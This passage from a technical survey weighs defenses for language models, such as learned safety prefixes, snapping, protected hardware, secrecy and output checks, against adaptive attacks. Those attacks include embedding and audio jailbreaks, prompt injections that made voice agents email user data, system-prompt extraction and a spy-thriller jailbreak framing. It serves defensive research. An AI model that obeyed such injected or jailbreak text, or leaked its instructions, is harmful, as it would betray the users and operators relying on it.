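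This is the strongest resistance to fine-tuning measured among the defenses discussed here, but the attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the model's training. The classifier alone used about 0.8% of the training compute, so an attacker with that same amount of compute could train on roughly 15 times as much text as the test used. An attacker with enough money could even train a new model on the missing documents, which is why Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model.

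Suppressing the knowledge during training may force an attacker to do even more fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text but regularly interrupted this with steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a superficially similar method, adding false documents about biology to the training data. This brought no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even false documents taught them the vocabulary.

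A more basic limit of filtering is that the model can still use facts someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers made this harder, so the two defenses complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The practical danger depends on what the model adds. Finding the answer in a paper the attacker already has may help them little, but turning that paper into a working plan could help them a lot.

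The tests used models that were weak for their size and measured their knowledge of harmless facts that stood in for dangerous ones. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it is allowed to learn. This defense also can't stop prompt injection, because a model needs no forbidden knowledge to obey an injected order to forward someone's e-mails. It only needs to be able to read and follow instructions, and a model that couldn't do that would be useless.

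### Protected hardware

The remaining option is to let people run a model on their own machines without giving them access to its weights. Some processors and GPUs can keep data encrypted outside the chip and shield it from the machine's owner while a program uses it. They can also sign a record of the program they have loaded, which is called remote attestation. A developer could distribute encrypted weights and send the decryption key only to a chip whose attestation shows it is running an approved program that adds the safety prefix to every input.

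The operator could then no longer omit the prefix or fine-tune the model. The prefix would be as strong as before. The operator could still submit a counter-prefix made of free vectors if the program accepted embeddings, but would be limited to real tokens if it accepted only text. The approved program would also have to refuse fine-tuning requests, because an operator could use them to train away the prefix's effect. Customers would therefore lose much of what makes open weights attractive, such as the freedom to adapt and inspect the model.

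The hardware also has to resist attacks by its owner, who can physically tamper with it for as long as they like. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors. After a single successful extraction, anyone with a copy of the weights could run them on any computer without the prefix. The developer could revoke the compromised chip's access to future models, but could not recall the copies.

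## When the attacker reaches the model only through a service

An operator who runs the model on its own servers assembles the input, so an attacker can't leave out the safety prefix. The attacker can still add to the input. They have the most freedom when the service accepts raw vectors, somewhat less when it accepts images or sound, and the least when it accepts only plain text.

### Services that accept embeddings

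Users of commercial chat models can usually submit only text, but common programs for running open models, such as vLLM and SGLang, also accept embeddings. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that the client sends a matrix with one row per position, and the model uses these rows instead of looking up tokens in its own table. The operator has to switch this feature on in vLLM, and the documentation advises doing so only for trusted users because a matrix of the wrong shape can crash the server.

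NVIDIA promotes the feature in its Dynamo software as privacy protection, since the user's text never reaches the server. It protects little when the model is public, because anyone with the embedding table can look up which token each row stands for.

The operator may not control the whole input, even on its own server. With vLLM's completions interface, the client sends the complete prompt, including the system prompt and the markers between speakers. A safety prefix is present only if the operator runs another program in front of vLLM that inserts it. The chat interface instead places the client's vectors inside a message and builds the surrounding format itself, so the operator could make the prefix a fixed part of that format.

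NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a setup in which a proxy receives the user's text, converts it into embeddings and forwards them to the server. If outsiders can reach only the proxy, they can submit only text, even though the server accepts embeddings. The proxy is also a convenient place to add a safety prefix.

Careless configuration can give outsiders much more access. vLLM's *Security* page lists functions that work without a password even when the operator has set one for the main interface. One runs the model and another updates its weights. The page recommends a proxy that blocks everything except the functions users need.

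The known security flaws in this feature concern how the server unpacks the vectors. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes one published in November 2025. A client could send a matrix as a list of its nonzero entries and their positions. vLLM did not check the positions properly, so a malicious matrix could make the server write outside the memory reserved for it. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run their own code. According to a follow-up advisory on GitHub, the first fix only turned the feature off by default. The advisory proposed checking the positions.

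vLLM now also limits the memory that a submitted matrix may take up, by default to 2 gibibytes. That is enough for about 262,000 vectors of the size Llama 3.1 8B uses, at 16 bits per number. A counter-prefix needs only a handful, so a limit of this kind does nothing against it.

### Checking the vectors

An operator could also inspect the vectors, most simply by rejecting any that are unusually long. No vocabulary embedding in Llama 3.1 8B has a 1-norm above 47, so a limit slightly above that would exclude vectors as large as DefensiveTokens. But the first layer responds almost entirely to a vector's direction, so an attacker could shrink the vectors to a normal length and lose, at most, some of their influence in later layers.

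Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, considered geometric limits of this kind when designing an embedding-space attack for their own tests. The attack adjusts the embeddings of the harmful request itself. When it succeeded, the altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals, so such limits would have caught very little.

They also restricted the attack by ignoring all gradient components below a tiny threshold. Without this restriction, embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defense they tried. When they applied it, their own defense, AdLIRA, stopped about half of the attacks on Gemma 2 9B. AdLIRA trains a model to represent a disguised harmful request the same way as a plain one it would refuse. The table compares these results with those of PEZ, an attack that converts its vectors to the nearest real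 tokens at every step.

| Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack | PEZ, real tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

The two attacks differed in more than the use of real tokens. PEZ added up to 60 tokens before or after the request and had ten tries. People judged its results, while a language model judged those of the embedding attack. Still, the gap is large for every version of the model.

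An operator can replace every submitted vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, which is called snapping, so that only real tokens reach the model. The attacker must then find an attack made of real tokens, as PEZ does. With Llama 3's vocabulary, each position can carry about 17 bits of information after snapping, compared with about 65,000 bits for an unrestricted vector.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran into this obstacle in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They optimized a single vector that made reasoning models keep writing words such as "Wait" and "But" instead of finishing. On 50 school math problems, one model hit the 4,000-token limit every time with the vector and 2% of the time without it. Replacing the vector with the nearest token made the attack useless. Adding noise during the optimization, or repeatedly replacing the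 vector with the nearest token as it ran, did not fully solve the problem. They then wrote the vector into the model's embedding table under a trigger phrase, which requires control of the weights.

Their attack was designed to waste computation rather than produce harmful answers, but snapping should hurt embedding attacks in general, because the nearest token is often farther away than the vector can move before it stops working. An attacker who expects snapping would instead search among real tokens from the beginning, as GCG does. Snapping therefore limits the attacker to text attacks, which may still succeed.

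A weaker version of the check would run a text filter on the nearest tokens but pass the user's original vectors to the model. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes perturbations that changed the embeddings substantially but left the nearest token the same at every position. Given such perturbations, the filter could still block an openly harmful request, but it could not detect that the vectors had been altered.

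Snapping also removes most of the reason for accepting embeddings. A customer who has trained a soft prompt needs vectors that match no token, and a customer who wants privacy doesn't want the server to recover the text. An operator willing to snap every vector would therefore lose little by accepting only text.

### Images and sound

Snapping does not work for images because there is no fixed list of legitimate image vectors. Each pixel usually has three color values, each with 256 possible levels, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 adjustable numbers. Changing one number by a single level moves the resulting vectors only slightly, so an attacker can follow the gradient almost as easily as with free vectors. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) gives this continuity as the basic reason vision models are so easy to attack.

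vLLM can also accept image and audio embeddings that the client has already computed. An operator who allows this no longer limits the attacker to vectors that some image or recording can produce.

Sound gives an attacker similar freedom. An audio model converts a recording into a sequence of vectors, often called audio tokens, and passes them to the language model. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the weights and can make small changes to a recording but cannot change the accompanying text. On Qwen3-Omni, the jailbreaks succeeded 87% of the time when the attack could adjust the whole recording at each step, and 86% when it adjusted only the quarter of the audio tokens with the strongest gradients. That quarter could differ from step to step, so the changes may cover more than a quarter of the finished recording. Optimizing the whole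 recording first and then deleting the less important changes did not work.

The closest parallel to a contest between prefixes comes from an injection attack called AudioHijack. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimized recordings that a victim might give to an assistant, such as a meeting or a piece of music. The attacker knows the model's weights but not what the user will ask. The researchers found that an attack could fail in a new context because the recording and the rest of the input competed for the model's attention, so they optimized each recording across many contexts and added a loss term that rewarded attention to the recording.

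AudioHijack's average success rates on 13 models were between 79% and 96% in contexts not used to build the attack. Some of these models convert sound into entries from a fixed vocabulary before processing it, which should block the gradient. The attack avoided this by replacing the discrete choice of an entry with random sampling that gradients can pass through. The researchers also made the changes to the audio resemble natural echo so that listeners would not notice them.

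Recordings optimized on public weights also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. The recordings made the agents run searches, download malicious files and email user information. Companies often sell access to a model as a service and also publish its weights, or those of a closely related model, so an attacker can prepare the recording on their own hardware.

AudioHijack's main results do not involve a learned safety prefix. But the attack is designed to draw the model's attention away from context the attacker doesn't know, and a prefix would be part of that context.

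Attacks on audio models don't always need gradients. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks and defenses on ten open models. Trying many acoustic variations of a request and keeping the best one exposed serious weaknesses. Wrapping the request in a story was also effective and much quicker. As the tested defenses made the models more robust, they also made them less useful for harmless requests.

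### Twelve defenses against adaptive text attacks

An attacker limited to text cannot fine-tune a vector, but can still adapt to the defense. The study by Nasr and colleagues is the broadest test of what this achieves. All their attacks use a loop that proposes inputs, measures how well they work against the defended model, and uses the results to propose better ones. They built four versions:

- A gradient-based attack estimates useful changes in embedding space and converts them back to tokens.
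- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks, using its success so far as the reward.
- A search attack keeps a population of promising texts and has a language model rewrite them.
- In a competition with more than 500 participants, people wrote attacks by hand.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rate they reported for an automated attack.

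| Defense | How it works | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the data | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized defensive prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Changes internal states for harmful text | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
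| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the data stop a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a dummy task | 95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had looked far stronger against fixed attacks, letting through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo. The successful attacks were often ordinary sentences. In one, the attacker claimed that the model had to add a stranger to a chat group before it could complete the user's request. Repeating the user's task, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help against this attack because it is worded as part of that task.

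On a selection of scenarios, the human participants succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. This compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with a single algorithm, but a popular service also faces many attackers at once.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues published Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), a jailbreak defense that is the closest of the 12 defenses to a safety prefix. They collected existing jailbreaks, generated more with automated attacks, and used gradients to find a prompt that prevented harmful answers to these inputs. A later attacker can use other inputs, so Nasr and colleagues tested whether the prompt would withstand them, using RPO's original evaluation procedure and requests from HarmBench. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%.

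One successful attack asked the model to help with a spy thriller by writing the notes of a disillusioned scientist, who is recording methods for making disruptive materials with simple equipment. The text contains no strange tokens and hardly resembles an optimized attack string. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with defensive prompts such as RPO and those that worked without them.

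PAT, the prefix developed by Mo and colleagues, had looked far stronger in their own adaptive tests. It may be better than RPO, since they trained it against a simulated attacker that kept adapting its attack string. But their tests used standard attacks on a different model and other requests, and PAT did much worse in an independent test. Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from how hard the attackers tried.

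Despite the 96% result against RPO, Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based text attacks "still unreliable". They mean that the attacks do not work consistently, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. The attacks are also slow. GCG tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. The researchers generally recommend reinforcement learning, search and human effort instead.

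This weakens one argument for learned prefixes, because the defender's larger search space mainly hinders attackers who rely on gradients. A language model can attack by writing plausible stories or fake office policies, without searching embedding space, and might do better against DefensiveTokens than GCG did.

### Static and adaptive tests in 2026

Meta-SecAlign had one of the largest drops in robustness in the study. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early defenses for image classifiers, which also failed when they were trained only on fixed or weak attacks. SecPO, which trains on optimized injections, did much better against the same kind of search.

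Other researchers found smaller but substantial gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven injection defenses, including Meta-SecAlign, on AgentDojo. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defense. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, MELON and PIGuard, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

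The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the selection may account for part of the increase between the two averages. But a more persistent attacker might have done better than 50%, as the 96% against Meta-SecAlign suggests.

Two further studies tested other defenses, one against jailbreaks and the other against injections. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared an attacker who used a single fixed prompt per request with one who had ten attempts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to ignore an injection. BCT trains the model to write the same answer as it would without the injection,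 while ACT trains it to have the same hidden states just before the answer.

| Defense | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Spotlighting, reminder and output check | Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| BCT | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.4% | 57.4% |
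| ACT | GPT-OSS-20B | 29.6% | 37.0% |

The first four rows are from Bayoumi and colleagues. The last two are from Shah and colleagues, who used different benchmarks for fixed and adaptive attacks. A developer who tested only fixed attacks would have chosen BCT over ACT, although ACT held up better against an attacker trained on the defended model. On Phi-4-reasoning, however, BCT did better under adaptive attack, though it damaged ordinary performance. Neither method held up on a small Gemma model.

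The handwritten prompts in the table reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate by 14 to 18 points. This helps, but less than expected. Judging by tests with fixed attacks, the best combination would let through only about one request in ten, yet the adaptive attacker succeeded on almost half of the requests within ten attempts.

He and colleagues also trained their own defense, RETA, which teaches the model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's task. The training examples come from an attacker rewarded both for succeeding and for finding new kinds of deception. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in at most 10% of cases. Like SecPO, RETA changes the model's weights and was tested by its own developers. Defenses generally fail under adaptive attack, but these two results suggest that there are exceptions, at least for prompt injection, when training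 includes strong and varied attacks.

### Keeping the prefix secret

Everything above assumes that attackers can adapt to the defense, but they may not know the prefix $t$. An attacker who has only the public weights can't compute gradients through the complete input or test an attack offline. They have to optimize with a guessed prefix and hope the attack still works on the service.

Secrecy can help a lot against an attacker who doesn't try to guess what is hidden. PAT, for example, stopped almost all GCG strings optimized without its prefix, but secrecy helped MELON much less.

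An attacker can also learn from the service's replies, but in the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, most of the attacker's advantage came from extra attempts, which a secret system prompt does not prevent. The attacker could not see the system prompt and didn't know which defense was in use, but still broke the layered defense on 45.0% of requests. When the researchers repeated the attack on 100 requests, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed, it still succeeded on 41.

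### Attacks prepared on other models

An attacker who can't copy the service's model can prepare attacks on a public one and hope that they transfer. Text attacks seem to transfer better than image attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. Some suffixes transferred, whereas earlier image attacks had failed to transfer between models of the same family. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that all the models read the same text, while each adapter turns an image into vectors in its own way, so an image attack behaves like an attack on one model's internal representation.

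Attack images can be made to transfer better between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced poor transfer to patterns that fit one model too closely. Its method, UltraBreak, transforms and smooths the image during optimization, and accepts any response with the right meaning instead of requiring one exact opening. The resulting images worked on several models and for many harmful requests. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) avoids gradients by changing the image slightly and observing how the output changes. Its images also transferred, with a success rate of up to 64% on MiniGPT-4.

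A service that puts a secret prefix in front of a public model is an easier target than an unfamiliar model, because the attacker has everything except the prefix. They could train $K$ prefixes $t_1,\dots,t_K$ with a published method and look for a single attack that works against all of them:

$$\max_a\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S([t_k;x;a])$$

This resembles what AudioHijack does with unknown user instructions. Its success in new contexts suggests the approach could also work against an unknown prefix, although a safety prefix, unlike ordinary instructions, resists the attack.

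### Extracting the prefix

An attacker can also try to get the service to reveal its prompt. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in the system prompts of commercial models and had a language model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three in a single response. The models had their default safety settings and no added defense.

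Against defensive instructions, the attacker often made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. A prompt that ranked the operator's instructions above the user's held for 246 rounds before it failed, so it would have appeared secure in a short test.

A prefix made of learned vectors has no words to reveal, but if the underlying model is public, an attacker could collect the service's replies $y_j$ to a set of inputs $x_j$ and train a substitute prefix $t'$ to reproduce them:

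$$\min_{t'}\;-\sum_j\log p_\theta(y_j\mid[t';x_j])$$

This is ordinary prompt tuning, with the service providing the labels. The substitute's values could differ from the original's, as long as it affected the model similarly enough for attacks optimized against it to work on the service.

### Why security practice does not rely on secrecy

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and that only a key needs to remain secret, a principle associated with the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. For prompt injection, He et al. make the same assumption and give the attacker every technical detail except secret credentials.

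Keeping a safety prefix secret can delay an attacker and has little downside for a private service, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the service is secure. An operator who treats the prefix as a cryptographic key and the training method as the public part is relying on two properties that the prefix lacks. An attacker without a good key has practically no chance of success, and wrong guesses reveal almost nothing about the key. An attack on a language model, however, may work without any knowledge of the prefix, and every reply from the service reflects the prefix's influence.

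### Changing the prefix

An operator could also use several prefixes and choose one at random for each request. This can help even if the attacker knows all of them, as long as they can't predict the choice. If $\pi$ gives the probability of each prefix, then

$$\min_\pi\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}[S(a,t)]\;\le\;\min_t\max_a S(a,t)$$

because always using the best single prefix is one of the options on the left. In the earlier toy game, prefixes 1 and 2 each stopped only one of the two attacks. Choosing between them at random cuts the attacker's success rate from 100% to 50%, though prefix 3, at 40%, would be better still.

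Choosing the prefix at random helps less when the attacker can try again. Even if a better set of prefixes cut the chance of success to 10% per attempt, an attacker who made twenty attempts, each against a new random prefix, would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who plants an injection on a web page doesn't need to retry. If 1,000 users' assistants read the page, each with its own random prefix, a 10% success rate means the attack works against about 100 of them.

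Randomization also depends on the prefixes having different weaknesses. Several DefensiveTokens prefixes trained from different random seeds would all act on the same frozen weights and be trained on the same two attack patterns. An injection that exploits a gap in the training data might get past all of them.

The operator could instead replace the prefix from time to time. Attack strings tuned closely to the old prefix might then stop working, and any substitute prefix an attacker had trained would be out of date. Attacks such as the spy thriller, which don't depend on the details of the prefix, would probably still work.

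### Safeguards outside the model

A service can protect itself in ways that don't depend on the prefix. It can check inputs and outputs, limit how often someone can query the model, suspend accounts, and restrict what the model can do.

An advantage of checking the output is that the checker doesn't need to see the attacker's text. In the layered defense of Bayoumi and colleagues, the model reads its own response in a new context and judges whether it is harmful. The researchers attribute most of the defense's advantage over a single defensive prompt to this check. But false refusals also rose, from 9.6% to 19.6% of harmless requests on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama 3.1. These requests were meant to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer false refusals.

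An earlier version of the same defense protected only the prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky, to avoid this drawback. The classifier labeled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Results for PromptGuard and similar detectors show that input filters based on language models have the same weakness as the models they protect.

An attacker's prompt can't override a fixed rule in ordinary software. Deep and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any response containing pieces of the system prompt, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result is weaker than it sounds, because their scoring counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared in the response exactly as written, which is also what the filter checked for. A response that spelled the secret backward could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Several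 of the researchers also work for a company that sells tools for testing such defenses. Such a rule is useful when the operator knows exactly which text to block, but it can't catch every harmful answer to a jailbreak.

For prompt injection, the operator can limit the damage without recognizing the attack. Systems such as CaMeL plan the model's actions before it reads any untrusted data, so an instruction hidden in the data can't change the plan. This works less well when the right action depends on what the data contain. The operator can also withhold permissions. An assistant that summarizes web pages doesn't need to send e-mail, and if the surrounding software gives it no way to do so, even a perfect counter-prefix can't make it forward someone's messages.

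## What attack and defense cost as both sides add compute

A defense that eventually fails can still be worth having if breaking it takes much more compute than building it. Whether it does depends on how much compute each side needs and how those amounts change as both sides add more.

### How the balance shifts with investment

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance between attack and defense changes in wars and cyberattacks as both sides invest more. The ratio of attack spending to defense spending can change as investments grow, though earlier scholars often treated it as fixed. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the ratio is 3 to 1, but $6 million may not be enough to overcome a $2 million defense.

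Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore made the balance a function of investment. Let $F(A,D)$ be the success an attacker can expect after investing $A$ against a defender who has invested $D$. For a chosen level of success $S^*$, they compute

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D)=S^*\}}$$

which is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attack investment that reaches $S^*$. If $R$ rises with $D$, growing investment favors the attacker. If it falls, growth favors the defender.

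One of their models concerns software with $N$ undiscovered flaws. Both sides search at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

$$\min(A,N)\left(1-\frac{\min(D,N)}{N}\right)$$

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides put the same effort into finding them. If each side finds two, the attacker has an average of 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 at eight and to zero at ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, and helps the defender later, because the defender misses few of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

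The defender's late advantage depends on the model having few enough weak points to fix them all, and it isn't clear that language models do. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ different strings of 20 tokens, far too many to train on one by one. But training on one string can also protect against similar ones, so the advantage depends on how many different kinds of weakness there are, which nobody knows.

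### Attack compute against defense compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute attackers and defenders need. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They turned most of these models into classifiers, which decide, for example, whether an email is spam. An attack succeeded if it made the model change a label it had previously got right, so scoring needed no judge.

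The main attack was GCG, which optimized ten tokens at the end of each text. Before any defensive training, larger models were not reliably safer. On movie reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it did better against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about fifty times smaller.

More attack compute, by contrast, helped in a regular way. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attack compute, the results roughly followed a straight line of the form

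$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

so the odds of success grew as $\kappa^a$. The attacker hit no wall beyond which extra compute stopped helping.

Howe and colleagues defended the models with repeated rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model on 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from clean texts. They increased the training attack from 8 to 64 GCG steps over the rounds. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total.

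For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% attack success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must do the same to keep up. Every slope was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute.

To see what this means, take an illustrative slope of 0.6. The attack compute needed is then

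$$A = c\,D^{0.6}$$

for some constant $c$. Ten times the defense compute forces the attacker to spend only about four times as much, and a thousand times the defense compute only about 63 times as much. To make attacks ten times as expensive, the defender would have to spend about 46 times as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio $R$ grows as $D^{0.4}$ in this example, so growth favors the attacker throughout.

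The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute to begin with. The attack compute in these plots is for a single text, with a 2% chance of success, while the defense compute is the total for training that protects every text. Even with a slope below 1, a defender could use less compute than thousands of attackers combined, since each attacker has to run a separate attack.

### Larger models

At the same defense budget, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, Howe and colleagues expect that attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

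Part of this shift may arise simply because each attack step and each training step takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. If the slope is 0.6 and we count both sides' compute in operations, that alone multiplies the compute an attack needs at a given defense budget by $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, even if the larger model is no harder to fool. The attacker does need this extra compute, but the increase comes from running a larger model.

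In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed the spam results for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, following a preregistered plan. The defense compute needed to reduce the ASR to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

This exponent happens to equal the slope in the example above, but it measures how the compute needed for defense grows with model size while the attack stays at 128 GCG steps. On a model ten times as large, those steps take roughly ten times as much compute, while the defender needs only about four times as much. Canale's result therefore also suggests that size helps the defender. However, the training recipe varied with model size, and training used the same kind of attack as the test.

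### A change of position

Howe and colleagues also tested whether training against suffixes protected the models when the attack string was somewhere else. When they inserted it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model reliably benefited from the adversarial training. They ran this last test with only one random seed because the model has to reprocess all the text after a prefix each time the prefix changes, so the attack takes much more compute.

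A defense trained against suffix attacks protects far less than its curve suggests when the attacker can choose where to put the optimized text. More training against suffixes increases the compute needed for suffix attacks but barely changes the compute needed for prefix attacks. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page can often put optimized text either before or after their own instruction. In the GCG test of DefensiveTokens, the optimized text came after the instruction.

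None of the curves covers a chat model, an attack with free vectors or a learned prefix. The defenders trained all the model's weights, and the attackers used only tokens. A prefix of five vectors could have a worse curve, because its 20,480 parameters may leave little to improve after the first rounds of training. The slope would then approach zero, and more defense compute would not make attacks harder. This is a guess, but it is straightforward to test by adversarially training prefixes with increasing compute budgets and measuring how much compute GCG and an embedding-space attack need to reach the same ASR against each one.

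### Cheaper ways to spend defense compute

Finding training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that searching in the model's continuous internal space would take less and could change the slopes in the defender's favor. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this.

A search that needs less compute might move the curve without changing its slope. *MIXAT* estimates that embedding-space training takes about a tenth as much compute as training on fresh GCG strings. If the examples it found were just as useful, a defender with the same budget could do ten times as much training. At a slope of 0.6, attacks would then need about four times as much compute, but this gain would come only once, and further increases in the defender's budget would help as little as before. To change the slope, the search would have to keep finding weaknesses in later rounds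 that GCG would miss. Its examples may also be less useful than GCG's, since embedding-space training brought no improvement in the SecPO experiments.

A defender can also spend compute on each request, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this kind of extra computation on models that accept images, while an attacker used gradients to change the pixels. It did little for a model with only light adversarial training until the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 16 of 255 levels. Under that limit, even models without adversarial training benefited. The paper's explanation is that extra computation helps when the attacked input still resembles the training data. Free vectors need not resemble it at all, so extra computation may not help much against them. The defender also has to spend the extra compute on every request, including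 harmless ones.

### The price of a prefix and the price of an attack

Training DefensiveTokens took an hour on four A100 GPUs. After that, the defense only requires processing five more vectors per request. Chen and colleagues did not try to reduce the training cost because they expect model providers to be wealthy. They did not report how much compute their GCG attacks used.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG on 200 harmful requests for up to ten steps, testing 128 candidates at each step. This took 3 to 10 hours on one L40S GPU, depending on the size of the model, or about one to three minutes per request. A usual run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step tests 200 times as many candidates, so if time grows in proportion, it would take roughly 3 to 10 hours per request.

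| Task | GPU time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training DefensiveTokens | 4 hours (A100) | Every request |
| GCG, ten steps | 1–3 minutes (L40S) | One request |
| GCG, usual length (extrapolated) | 3–10 hours (L40S) | One request |
| Embedding-space attack | 5 seconds (H100) | One request |

The GPUs differ in speed, and none of these attacks was run against DefensiveTokens, so only large differences in GPU time are meaningful. A thorough GCG attack on one request takes about as much GPU time as training the whole prefix. An attacker who can submit vectors could run nearly 3,000 attacks in the same four GPU-hours, based on the five seconds per attack that Beyer and colleagues measured on a faster chip. Being able to submit vectors therefore reduces the GPU time per attack by a factor of a thousand or more.

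The defender's main economic advantage is reuse, since one prefix guards every request. But a universal attack gives the attacker the same advantage. If an individual attack costs $c$ and a universal one costs $U$, attacking $n$ requests costs about

$$\min(nc,\;U)$$

If, for example, $c$ were one GPU-minute and $U$ were four GPU-hours, the universal attack would take less total compute from the 241st request onward. Each further request would then add almost no compute for either the attacker or the defender.

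A universal attack does not necessarily need much compute. The attack on Llama 2 made at most 90 passes over 130 requests, or fewer than 12,000 examples, while DefensiveTokens trained on about 51,000. However, Llama 2 had no safety prefix, and attacking a model with one might take more compute.

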